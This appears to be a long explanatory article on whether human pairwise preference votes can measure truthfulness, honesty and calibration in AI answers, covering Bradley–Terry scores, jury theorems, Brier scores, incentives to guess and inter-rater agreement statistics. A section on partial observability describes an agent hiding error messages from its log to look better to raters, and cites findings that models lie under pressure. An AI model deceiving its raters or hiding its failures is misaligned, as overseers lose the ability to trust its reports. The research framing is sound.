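# Human pairwise preference as a test of truthfulness and calibration in AI answers

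## What it means to judge truthfulness by comparing two answers

In pairwise comparison, a person looks at two items side by side and picks the better one. Psychologists have used this method since the nineteenth century to study perception. AI researchers now use it to rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Two models answer the same question, people choose the answer they prefer, and the model whose answers win more often ranks higher. Developers also train models on these choices so that the models produce more of what people choose.

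A choice of this kind records a preference. People generally prefer true answers to false ones, and many would rather have an answer that sounds only as certain as the evidence allows, so the choices could in principle serve as a test of both qualities. How good a test depends on what the raters can tell about two answers from reading them. (Raters are the people who make the judgements, whether paid crowdworkers, subject experts or ordinary users.)

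### From one prompt to a score

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the public website of the same name, which is the best-known form of the procedure. A visitor types in any prompt, and the site shows replies from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor votes for one reply, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or continues the conversation until one model seems better. The site names the models only after the vote. About 90,000 people cast some 240,000 votes between April 2023 and January 2024.

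Studies with recruited raters follow much the same steps, usually with prompts the researchers picked. Under the guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), raters see two responses labelled only A and B, and the labels swap at random from item to item. This prevents raters from linking a label to one system, and means that any habit of favouring the first answer affects both models equally. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used the same design on a small scale, with three non-expert raters who compared 150 pairs of responses in random order and could answer A, B or tie.

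The question raters answer varies more between studies than the rest of the procedure. In some studies raters pick the better answer, and in others they judge a named quality, such as helpfulness. In nearly all studies, they choose between the answers rather than score each out of ten because, as Chiang and colleagues point out, it is difficult to hold a large and varied group to one grading standard. Two raters might give the same answer a seven and a five, yet agree on which of two answers they prefer.

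The simplest way to pool the choices is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer comes out ahead. A common convention counts a tie as half a win, so a model with 60 wins, 20 ties and 20 losses has a win rate of 70 percent. But a win rate depends on the opposition, and a model that has met only weak rivals will look better than it is. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives every language model a single score s and derives the chance of a win from the gap between two scores:

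P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

When the scores are equal, the chance that A is preferred is one half, and it rises towards certainty as A's lead grows. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change this chance, because it depends only on the differences between scores.

For example, in votes on Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 68 percent against an older version of GPT-4. This corresponds to a score gap of 0.75, since 1/(1 + exp(−0.75)) is 0.68. The older GPT-4 had a win rate of 59 percent against a model called Mixtral, a gap of 0.36. Adding the two gaps puts GPT-4 Turbo 1.11 ahead of Mixtral and predicts a win rate of 75 percent, which matches the actual votes between those two models. The fit is not always this close, and the same calculation with Mistral Medium as the intermediate model instead of the older GPT-4 predicts 72 percent. In practice, a program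 fits all the scores at once by computing the set that makes the recorded votes most probable.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who devised it in 1928 to rate chess players. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had published a similar model a year earlier. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's version in 1952, and statisticians have since applied it to wine tastings, journal citations and the choice of fonts. Hamilton and colleagues also discuss how, given which items were compared and how often, the estimate depends only on each item's number of wins. This matters for truthfulness because a vote cast for an answer's correctness adds exactly as much to a model's score as a vote cast for its layout.

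### Where the choice is itself the measurement

Judging by pairwise preference does no harm for some qualities, such as the realism of computer-generated pictures. In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) showed 24 participants 200 pairs of images each and asked which image had the more realistic surface texture (fur, skin, foliage or fabric). The images came from eight generators and two sets of real photographs. The photographs ranked clearly highest, while the generators won about half of their comparisons or fewer. When the researchers randomly split the participants into two groups of twelve, the groups produced nearly the same ranking, with a median correlation of 0.92. Xu and colleagues trace the method to Gustav Fechner's work in the 1860s and justify using it because perceived realism has no clear external standard and rests more on subjective preference.

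How real a picture looks is a fact about the people looking at it. Enough of their choices, carefully collected, measure that fact, and there is no higher standard to check them against. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models*, Stein and colleagues (2023) collected 207,000 judgements from more than 1,000 paid participants. They explicitly treated human perception of realism as the ground truth, reasoning that the makers of image generators want pictures that look photographic to humans.

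When a study measures how things appear to people, even their mistakes are useful data. *HYPE* (Zhou et al., 2019) scored image generators by how often viewers confused real and generated faces. A score of 50 percent means that viewers cannot tell the two apart, and Zhou and colleagues call anything higher "hyper-realism". At that level, viewers are wrong about where the pictures came from more often than they are right.

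Raters' preferences do not determine whether an answer is true. If most raters take a false answer for a true one, they have made an error. Splitting them into two groups and finding the same error in both would show only that the false impression is stable. Finding the error requires a reference label, which is a verdict on correctness reached independently of the raters. Chiang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between tests of language models that score answers against a ground truth and tests that score them by human preference, and they place their own site in the second group. They justify this by arguing that many complex tasks have no definitive right answer, or none that anyone can establish. That is a fair reason to rely on votes for a wedding speech or a travel plan, but a much weaker one for a question about a drug dose.

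When raters know the subject, their choices can carry information about truth. A pharmacist comparing two answers about a dose, for example, will often choose the true one because they know it is true. Estimating how much of this information remains in the pooled votes requires assumptions about what else influences raters.

### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

Three properties are easy to confuse when people ask whether an AI model "tells the truth". The question "How many electoral votes does a candidate need to win the US presidency?" is enough to distinguish them. The correct number is 270. Here are four possible answers.

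| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "A candidate needs 270 votes." | "I think it is 270, but I am not sure." |
| **False** | "A candidate needs 250 votes." | "I think it is 250, but I am not sure." |

The top and bottom rows differ in truthfulness, which is how well an answer matches the world. The columns differ in assertiveness, which is how certain an answer sounds, whether or not it is accurate. A rater can tell at a glance how assertive an answer is, but has to know the number or look it up to judge whether the answer is true.

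Honesty concerns whether an answer matches what the model believes, which the table doesn't show. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if, for every statement S, its stating S implies that S is true, and as honest if its stating S implies that it believes S. A model that believes the number is 250 and answers "250" is honest but wrong. A model that believes it is 270 and answers "250" is lying. A model that believes it is 250 but answers "270" because the user seems to expect it is truthful but dishonest. Evans and colleagues also note that a system that states nothing trivially satisfies both definitions, so a useful test has to reward informative answers as well as penalise false ones.

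Zou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Representation Engineering* that a false answer can come from either a lack of knowledge or dishonesty, and that checking answers against the facts does not reveal which. To distinguish the two, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used prompts that pressured each model to say something false, then compared its responses with its answers to neutral questions meant to establish its beliefs on the same point. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). More knowledgeable models can therefore score well on a test of truthfulness without being any more honest. Raters in a pairwise comparison see only the finished answers, with no answers to neutral questions to compare them with.

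Calibration is how closely a model's stated certainty matches how often it is right. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of a calibrated model, which is correct 80 percent of the time when it claims 80 percent confidence. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) uses the same definition, with confidence expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so no single cell of the table can be called calibrated or miscalibrated. Suppose a model gives 100 answers in the style of the right-hand column, and its readers take "I think" to mean a 60 percent chance. The model is perfectly calibrated on those answers if 60 are true and 40 are false. A confident "270" may come from a poorly calibrated model that sounds just as sure when it is wrong.

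Sources use "truthful" and "honest" differently, which makes studies harder to compare. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models describes a "truthful" model as one that sincerely asserts only what it believes, which Evans and colleagues call honesty. Under the constitution, calibration is also part of honesty, and Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. By that standard, a model that was sure of its answer would be at fault for hedging "270". Askell and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had earlier used "honest" to cover accurate information, calibration and openness about the model's own knowledge.

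### An early case: Anthropic's assistant of 2022

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported one of the first large efforts to build an assistant from pairwise choices. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and, at each turn, were asked to choose the more "helpful and honest" of two possible replies. A second model, the preference model, learned to predict their choices, and the assistant was then trained to produce replies that the preference model scored highly. This method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

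The question asked about two qualities but allowed only one answer. The researchers told the crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but otherwise let them follow their own intuitions about what helpful meant. They selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and conversation, did not screen them for the accuracy of their choices, and did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that led nowhere, though clicking the links would have exposed the problem. Bai and colleagues describe these addresses as probably among the simplest "lies" to debunk. A link makes a reply look better sourced, and that was evidently enough to win many of the votes.

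Bai and colleagues tested the preference model on comparisons for which researchers had already decided the better answer, and its choices matched theirs 86 percent of the time. It made three of its errors with high confidence. In each, the better reply was an admission of ignorance, and the worse one was thorough, well written and misleading. The worst case concerned US presidential elections. In one reply, the AI said it did not know and suggested a web search. The preference model strongly favoured the other reply, which claimed to draw on a government website and gave a fluent account of the Electoral College, but put the number of electors at 270 (there are 538) and the votes needed to win at 250.

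Bai and colleagues suggest that the preference model may have failed here because the material was unfamiliar. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading reply by hand, whereas the model had learned only from text written by models. The choice was also hard because "I don't know" cannot be false but gives the user no information. Someone asked for the more helpful and honest reply might knowingly choose an account that is mostly right. A preference for the fuller reply therefore doesn't show whether the judge missed the error or noticed it and accepted it.

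The same ambiguity affects the headline numbers. Anthropic hired professional writers to compose helpful and honest replies, and crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to theirs about 57 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues advise caution about generalizing that result to real tasks. It also doesn't show whether the assistant's replies contained more or fewer errors than the writers' replies.

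There was some evidence that the choices carried information about truth. After training, the larger models did better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. Bai and colleagues presume that their instruction to reward honest replies contributed to this. They still did not expect RLHF to be the best approach to honesty, and thought techniques other than pure human feedback might be more efficient and effective. They saw the greatest advantage of human feedback where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. Askell and colleagues had argued in 2021 that honesty is more objective than helpfulness or harmlessness, so developers may be able to train more of it without human input, for instance by checking a model's stated confidence in factual claims against how often those claims are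 correct.

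## What a choice between two answers can reveal in theory

A rater comparing two answers about how many electoral votes win the US presidency might see one that is correct but hesitant, "I think it is 270, but I am not sure," and one that is false but confident, "A candidate needs 250 votes." A small mathematical model of the rater shows what choices between such answers can measure.

### A rater who sometimes spots the error

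Suppose a rater notices that the confident answer is false with probability d, and then picks the true one. A rater who misses the error has only the style to go on, and picks the confident answer with probability c. The true answer can therefore win in two ways. Either the rater spots the error, or the rater misses it and happens to prefer the hedged answer anyway:

P(true answer wins) = d + (1 − d)(1 − c)

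If raters catch the error 30 percent of the time (d = 0.3) and otherwise choose the confident but false answer three times in four (c = 0.75), the true answer wins with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.475. The false answer wins the other 52.5 percent of the time, even though no rater in the model prefers an answer they know to be false. These values are illustrative, but experiments have measured how far assertiveness sways real raters.

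If a share d of raters catch the error in a confident false answer, and a share c of the rest choose that answer anyway, the true answer is chosen with probability 1 − c(1 − d). It has the advantage only when c(1 − d) is below one half. With c = 0.75, more than a third of raters have to catch the error. If style makes no difference to those who miss it (c = 0.5), it is enough for any share of raters to catch it. If those who miss it always choose the confident answer (c = 1), more than half of raters have to catch it.

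The model overestimates raters in some respects. It leaves out people who mistakenly believe that the number is 250, and people who notice an error but accept it because the answer is otherwise more useful. Both groups would reduce the true answer's share of the vote. However, d depends on a rater's time and tools as well as on the rater. Someone with a search engine and ten minutes will catch errors that they would miss at a glance.

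### What more raters add

Pooling votes helps only if each vote is more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose d is 0.3, so that each of 101 independent raters chooses the true answer with probability 0.475. The majority is then right only about 31 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent for a single rater. With 1,001 raters, the majority is right about 6 percent of the time. But if d rises to 0.4, each vote is right with probability 0.55, and a majority of 101 is right about 84 percent of the time.

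The condition behind these figures comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that the theorem assumes voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and that each is right with the same probability, which is above one half. The majority's chance of being right then rises towards 1 as the group grows. If each voter's probability of being right is below one half, the majority's chance falls towards 0 instead.

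Raters who never speak to one another can still violate the independence assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes this to common causes, such as shared evidence and shared concepts, which make many voters more likely to reach the same verdict. Two raters who learned the same misconception at school will tend to make the same mistake.

Suppose, for example, that raters catch 90 percent of the errors on half of the questions and none on the other half, with c still at 0.75. True answers then get 92.5 percent of the votes on the first half and 25 percent on the second, an average of 58.75 percent. Although that average is above 50 percent, a large panel's majority is right on only about 50 percent of the questions, because it gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong. One rater chosen at random would be right on 58.75 percent.

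Votes in this example are independent once the question is fixed, but on half of the questions raters are more often wrong than right. As the encyclopedia entry explains, accounting for everything that misleads voters makes independence plausible but also exposes cases where their competence falls below one half. Larger groups still do better under a weaker condition, though they don't become infallible. Competence must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The example fails this condition because raters are right 25 percent of the time on half of the questions and never right 75 percent of the time to compensate. Whether a large rater pool can be trusted on truthfulness therefore depends on how many questions contain errors that most raters miss.

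### Small differences and hidden ones

Different kinds of raters can produce the same win rate. The true answer wins 47.5 percent of votes when 30 percent of raters spot the error and 75 percent of the rest choose the confident answer (d = 0.3, c = 0.75). The result is the same when nobody spots the error and raters very slightly prefer the confident answer (d = 0, c = 0.525), or when nearly half spot it and everyone else chooses the confident answer (d = 0.475, c = 1). The votes contain no information about truth in the second case but a good deal in the third.

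A comparison with the styles reversed can separate d from c. If the true answer is confident and the false one is hedged, the true answer wins with probability d + (1 − d)c, or 0.825 in the original example. The true answer's win rates in the two comparisons add up to 1 + d, so 0.475 + 0.825 = 1.3 gives d = 0.3. This works only if someone already knows which answer is true, and if the rewording leaves the error equally easy to spot.

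Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, treats the same problem more generally. The standard Bradley–Terry model takes the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of a win divided by the chance of a loss) to be the difference in value between the two answers. Xing adds two terms:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β × (value of A − value of B)

Here β is the attention the rater gives to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. "Value" means the judgement the rater would reach after processing all the relevant information. Xing proves that votes alone cannot separate the three quantities, however many there are. A split near 50–50 may mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few raters notice, as when the other is fluent but contains a subtle factual error. The Bradley–Terry model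 treats both cases as a small difference in quality.

Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is better than B, and B is better than C. A's advantages are hard to see, so with moderate parameter values it wins only about 60 percent of votes against either B or C. B wins about 88 percent against C because C's faults are obvious. The majority is right for every pair, but after 100 comparisons of each, A has about 120 wins and B has about 128. When all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry order follows the number of wins, so B comes first.

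Scores of this kind cannot reproduce win rates that are inconsistent around a loop of models. Xing looked for such loops in votes from Chatbot Arena. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Inconsistency around loops made up 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds, while chance alone would produce 2.5 percent on average. A single score per model therefore comes close to describing the votes but does not fully describe them. The result only weakly supports the attention explanation because, as Xing notes, pooling different prompts and voters can produce the same pattern, and counting ties as half a win weakens the effect.

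Xing also suggests recording how long raters take. In an earlier experiment, 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response time indicated the size of the difference, which a single choice does not. This may not hold for paragraphs of text, where a rater who overlooks a false date may well decide quickly.

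### Why calibration needs more than one item

So far the trouble has come from raters who miss errors. Calibration can defeat a pairwise comparison even when the rater knows every answer.

Suppose two models make exactly the same claims, and 70 percent of them are true. One model adds "95% sure" to every claim, which is overconfident, and the other adds "70% sure", which is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, introduced in 1950 to assess weather forecasts, measures this difference. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

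| Stated confidence | Score when the claim is true (70% of items) | Score when the claim is false (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |

The calibrated model has the better average. Since the claims are identical, the whole difference of 0.0625 comes from miscalibration and equals the square of the gap between 0.95 and 0.70.

Suppose a rater who knows all the facts sees the two answers to each question and picks the one with the better Brier score. Whenever the claim is true, "95% sure" scores better, so the rater chooses the overconfident model on 70 percent of the items, which puts it 0.85 ahead on the Bradley–Terry scale. More raters and questions only make this result more precise. Condorcet's theorem doesn't help, because every individual verdict is already correct. On a true claim, the more confident answer was closer to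 the truth, but choosing it doesn't measure how often the same confidence accompanies a false claim.

Forecasting contests have the same problem. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) consider two forecasters who give an event chances of 80 and 90 percent. If both report what they believe, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20 percent chance. If the first forecaster reports more than 90 percent instead, they win if the event happens, which they think has an 80 percent chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always give forecasters a strict incentive to report their true beliefs unless it picks the winner partly by chance. A developer who tunes a model to win comparisons judged in this way has the same incentive to make it overstate its confidence.

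Averaging each model's scores over many items before comparing the models fixes this problem. Someone who thinks a claim has probability p of being true, and states the probability y, expects a Brier score of p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y². This is lowest when y equals p, so exaggeration worsens the average score over a long run of claims. In the example, the calibrated model has the better total on any set of claims in which more than 17.5 percent are false, which is the midpoint between the error rates of 5 and 30 percent that the two models' statements imply. A rater who compared total scores would favour the calibrated model about 85 percent of the time with sets of ten claims and about 98 percent of the time with sets of fifty.

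Another fix keeps the item-by-item format but takes account of how much better one answer is. Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery for each event, in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between their score and the other's. In the example of the two models, the overconfident one has a 54 percent chance on each true claim but only a 29 percent chance on each false one. Overall it wins about 47 percent of the lotteries, so the calibrated model comes out ahead. In ordinary voting, a narrow win and a large one both count as one vote, so the size of the difference is lost.

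The average Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and always says "80% sure" averages 0.10, better than the 0.21 of the perfectly calibrated model above, even though its stated confidence is ten percentage points too low. To measure calibration separately, evaluators group claims by stated confidence and check what fraction of each group is true. When answers contain phrases such as "I think" instead of percentages, evaluators also have to decide what probability each phrase conveys.

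### Honesty and the part raters do not see

Testing a model on questions with reference labels can establish whether its claims are true and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Honesty also depends on what the model takes to be true. A model might answer "270" sincerely or only to please the user, but the text is the same either way, so even expert raters have no basis for telling the two apart.

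*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the related case of a rater who sees only part of what an AI system does. In its main example, a software agent installs programs and can hide error messages from the log of its work. The rater reads two logs and picks the one that seems to come from the better work.

The analysis assumes a single rater whose values never change. After seeing a log, the rater assigns a probability to each thing that could have happened and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected value of the work. The rater then chooses between two logs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with these expected values in place of scores. Lang and colleagues admit that people do not reason this way, but they call the assumption optimistic because they expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

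Standard preference training doesn't account for information the rater is missing. Lang and colleagues prove that, if the same events always produce the same log, this training learns how good the work looks to the rater instead of how good it is, even with unlimited comparisons. An AI system trained on the result then maximises apparent value. The paper defines overestimation as the rater's error when work looks better than it is, and underestimation as the error when it looks worse. These errors lead to two failures.

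In deceptive inflation, the system gains apparent value while the rater's average overestimation grows. The agent that hides its errors does this when the rater thinks a log without errors probably means that the agent never attempted the risky installation, so hiding a failure looks better than showing it. In overjustification, the system reduces underestimation but loses real value. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In their software example, the rater would rather not read a long report of a successful installation, but the agent prints one because the rater might take silence to mean that the agent did nothing.

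Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the best-looking behaviour differs from the truly best behaviour. Apparent value minus real value equals overestimation minus underestimation. Moving from the truly best behaviour to the best-looking one raises apparent value and lowers real value, so the difference between them grows. This can happen only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both.

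The framework extends to written answers if a true answer is worth 1, a false one 0, and the rater is always certain. The average overestimation is then the share of answers that are false but that raters judge true, and the average underestimation is the share that are true but that they judge false. Making raters more suspicious reduces the first error and can increase the second. A rater who distrusts every unsupported claim will also reward answers that add unnecessary support.

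The most relevant result for evaluation is that votes, even when fitted perfectly, measure how good an answer appears to the rater. The theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification concerns systems optimised for those votes, so a model not trained to win them need not show either failure. Missing observations also differ from missing expertise. A rater who can read an entire answer but lacks the knowledge to judge it could look up the facts, whereas no rater can recover an error message that the agent has removed from the log.

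One of several remedies Lang and colleagues propose is to model what the rater believes on seeing each log and correct for it. In four small tests with a simulated rater, standard training led to the wrong action every time, while the corrected version found the best action in three, one of them by luck. Small mistakes in the model of the rater's beliefs have a limited effect as long as the choices contain enough information to recover the rater's values. That information is sometimes missing. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the rater's choices cannot reveal how much the rater would object to the suppression. The method also requires a detailed description of human beliefs, but these differ from person to person, and in complex settings people do not hold beliefs about every possible course of events.

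They also suggest combining many low-effort judgements with some high-effort ones in which the rater sees everything, and letting the rater ask the AI system about what the log leaves out. Asking the system would address honesty most directly, but it depends on getting the system to report what it knows. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, and Lang and colleagues list it as unsolved.

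### Rewards for guessing

The comparisons so far have involved two answers that each make a claim, but a model can also say "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models produce plausible falsehoods instead partly because most tests reward guessing. These tests usually give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

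Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One says "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets ten right and scores 70, so it ranks higher despite giving 30 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

They recommend stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions to each question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. A mistake loses one point at a threshold of 50 percent and nine points at 90 percent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested a related idea by rewarding "I don't know" during training on questions with checkable answers.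 Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

In pairwise comparison, the score for "I don't know" depends on the raters and on the other answer. Suppose first that raters know every answer, prefer a true answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a false answer, and choose either answer equally often when both are of the same kind. If the rival model abstains, guessing is better than abstaining only when the guess is more than 50 percent likely to be right, the same threshold as under a one-point penalty for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues' result that abstaining is never the best choice therefore does not hold for these well-informed raters.

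The incentive to guess returns as the rival becomes more accurate. If the rival answers and is right with probability q, independently of the guess, abstaining wins with probability 1 − q. A guess that is right with probability p wins with probability (1 + p − q)/2, so guessing is better when p is above 1 − q. Against a rival that is right 20 percent of the time, a model should answer only if it is more than 80 percent sure. Against one that is right 90 percent of the time, it should guess whenever it is more than 10 percent sure, because "I don't know" loses 90 percent of the time.

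With less informed raters, the incentive to guess rather than abstain can be stronger than in an ordinary test. Suppose raters catch 30 percent of false answers and, when they miss the error, prefer a definite answer to "I don't know" nine times in ten. An answer that is certain to be false then beats an abstention in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent of comparisons, whereas under ordinary marking both would score zero. Raters would have to catch more than 44 percent of false answers for such an answer to lose to an abstention more often than it wins.

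The benchmark closest to this situation in Kalai and colleagues' review is WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The instructions give 3 or 4 points to replies that provide no meaningful help, and 5 or 6 to fair replies with problems such as factual errors. Kalai and colleagues infer from this wording, not from a sample of graded replies, that "I don't know" may score below an answer containing falsehoods. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models: if a reward model favours length and confidence over accuracy, training on it pushes a language model towards detailed fabrication. The strength of that argument depends on how strongly the human choices used to train the reward model favour length and confidence over accuracy.

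One advantage of pairwise comparison is that a rater can choose a hedged falsehood over a confident one, whereas right-or-wrong marking gives both zero. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their division of responses into correct answers, errors and "I don't know" leaves out hedging and degrees of error.

The rules of a comparison can also give credit for abstaining. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applied such a rule to answers based on legal documents. When the documents contained enough to answer the question, the rule ranked an attempted answer above an abstention, and then ranked answers by whether the documents supported them and whether they were correct and complete. When the documents did not, the rule ranked abstaining above any attempt. Across 100 questions, each with six different selections of documents, this produced 1,220 clear preferences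 from 3,600 comparisons. A human rater applying the same rule would first have to work out whether the documents could answer the question.

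## How far raters agree and how agreement is measured

Most preference studies have no reference labels to check their raters against, so they usually report inter-rater agreement, which is how often different raters give the same verdict on the same item. This is easy to collect because it only takes a second verdict on some of the items. But the figure depends heavily on the formula and on how varied the verdicts are.

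### Raw agreement and the correction for chance

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. With more than two raters, researchers usually average it over all pairs of raters. Raters would agree on some items by chance. Two people who toss coins to choose between answers A and B agree half the time, and two people who say "no error" at random to 94 percent of answers agree on about 89 percent of them.

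Most agreement coefficients subtract the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divide by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that chance agreement is not observed. It is calculated from a model of how raters would assign labels if they had no shared basis for agreement, and the coefficients differ mainly in that model.

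James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews the common ones. Cohen's kappa, from 1960, is for two raters:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement. P_e is the product of the two raters' shares for each label, summed over all labels. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by pooling everyone's labels, and it requires the same number of ratings for each item. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing ratings, and on a numerical scale it can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

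Gwet's AC1, from 2001, has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of how doctors read scans of artificial joints, gives it as

AC1 = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = Σ π_q(1 − π_q) / (Q − 1)

where Q is the number of labels and π_q is the average share of ratings that went to label q. With two labels, P_e is 2π(1 − π), which is never more than 0.5. The idea behind it is that raters guess on only some of the items, and that a lopsided split between the labels is a sign that they rarely guess.

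### A worked example

Suppose two raters check 100 answers for factual errors.

| | Rater 2: none | Rater 2: error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: none** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **Rater 1: error** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 answers, so the raw agreement is 0.92. For kappa, the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so κ = (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. For AC1, P_e is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113)/(1 − 0.113), or about 0.91. Agreement on the same 100 answers therefore looks poor by kappa and excellent by AC1.

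Both numbers are correct. Raw agreement is high because nearly all the labels are "none", but the raters found few of the same errors. Of the ten answers that at least one rater flagged, both flagged only two. Kappa is low because it discounts agreement expected by chance, and two raters who rarely say "error" would mostly agree on "none" by chance.

Two variations make the difference clearer.

| Verdicts on 100 answers | Raw | Kappa | AC1 |
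|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rare: both "none" on 90, both "error" on 2, 4 flagged by each rater alone | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Errors common: both "none" on 46, both "error" on 46, 4 flagged by each rater alone | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| One rater flags 6, the other flags nothing | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |

When the labels divide evenly, the two coefficients are the same. In the last row, the raters never agree on an error, and the second may not have read the answers, yet AC1 is higher than in the original example. This is a serious weakness for a study of truthfulness, because errors are often rare and the raters' job is to find them.

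Statisticians call the first row the kappa paradox, and *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) gives an example. Raters scored AI models for geographic data on a list of attributes. They gave the same score to 13 of 14 models on one attribute and to all 14 on another, and the study reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. When every score is identical, the formula divides zero by zero, so the 0.00 for the second attribute is a convention. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), by contrast, two experts checked 129 factual statements against medical reviews, and the final labels were well spread, with 54 statements supported, 56 not supported and 19 contradicted. Raw agreement was 69 percent, and kappa (0.52) and AC1 (0.55) were nearly equal.

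Some researchers recommend AC1 when one label dominates, partly because it varies less from sample to sample. But *Multi-Label Agreement* also cites an argument by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated without repairing the original one. The replacement also makes the usual verbal grades misleading. A widely used scale calls a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 "moderate" and one between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* applied this scale to psychiatric diagnoses, and one set of ratings was moderate by kappa (0.565) but substantial by AC1 (0.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the scale for AC1. The AC1 of 0.64 that Hosking and colleagues reported for judgements of factuality therefore can't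 be read as a kappa of 0.64.

A report is most useful when it prints the full table of verdicts, because readers can then calculate any coefficient themselves. Without the table, it should give the raw agreement, how often each rater used each label, and at least one named coefficient. James also asks for confidence intervals and a description of who rated what. The intervals matter because kappa can depend on very few items. In the worked example, the standard large-sample formula gives a 95 percent interval from about −0.07 to 0.65. If the raters had agreed that two of the eight disputed answers contained errors, one flagged by each rater, kappa would have been 0.54.

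### Agreement in published preference data

The paradox matters much less for pairwise choices. When a study shuffles the order of the answers and doesn't allow ties, raters pick A and B about equally often. Chance agreement is then one half under both formulas, so kappa and AC1 both equal twice the raw agreement minus one.

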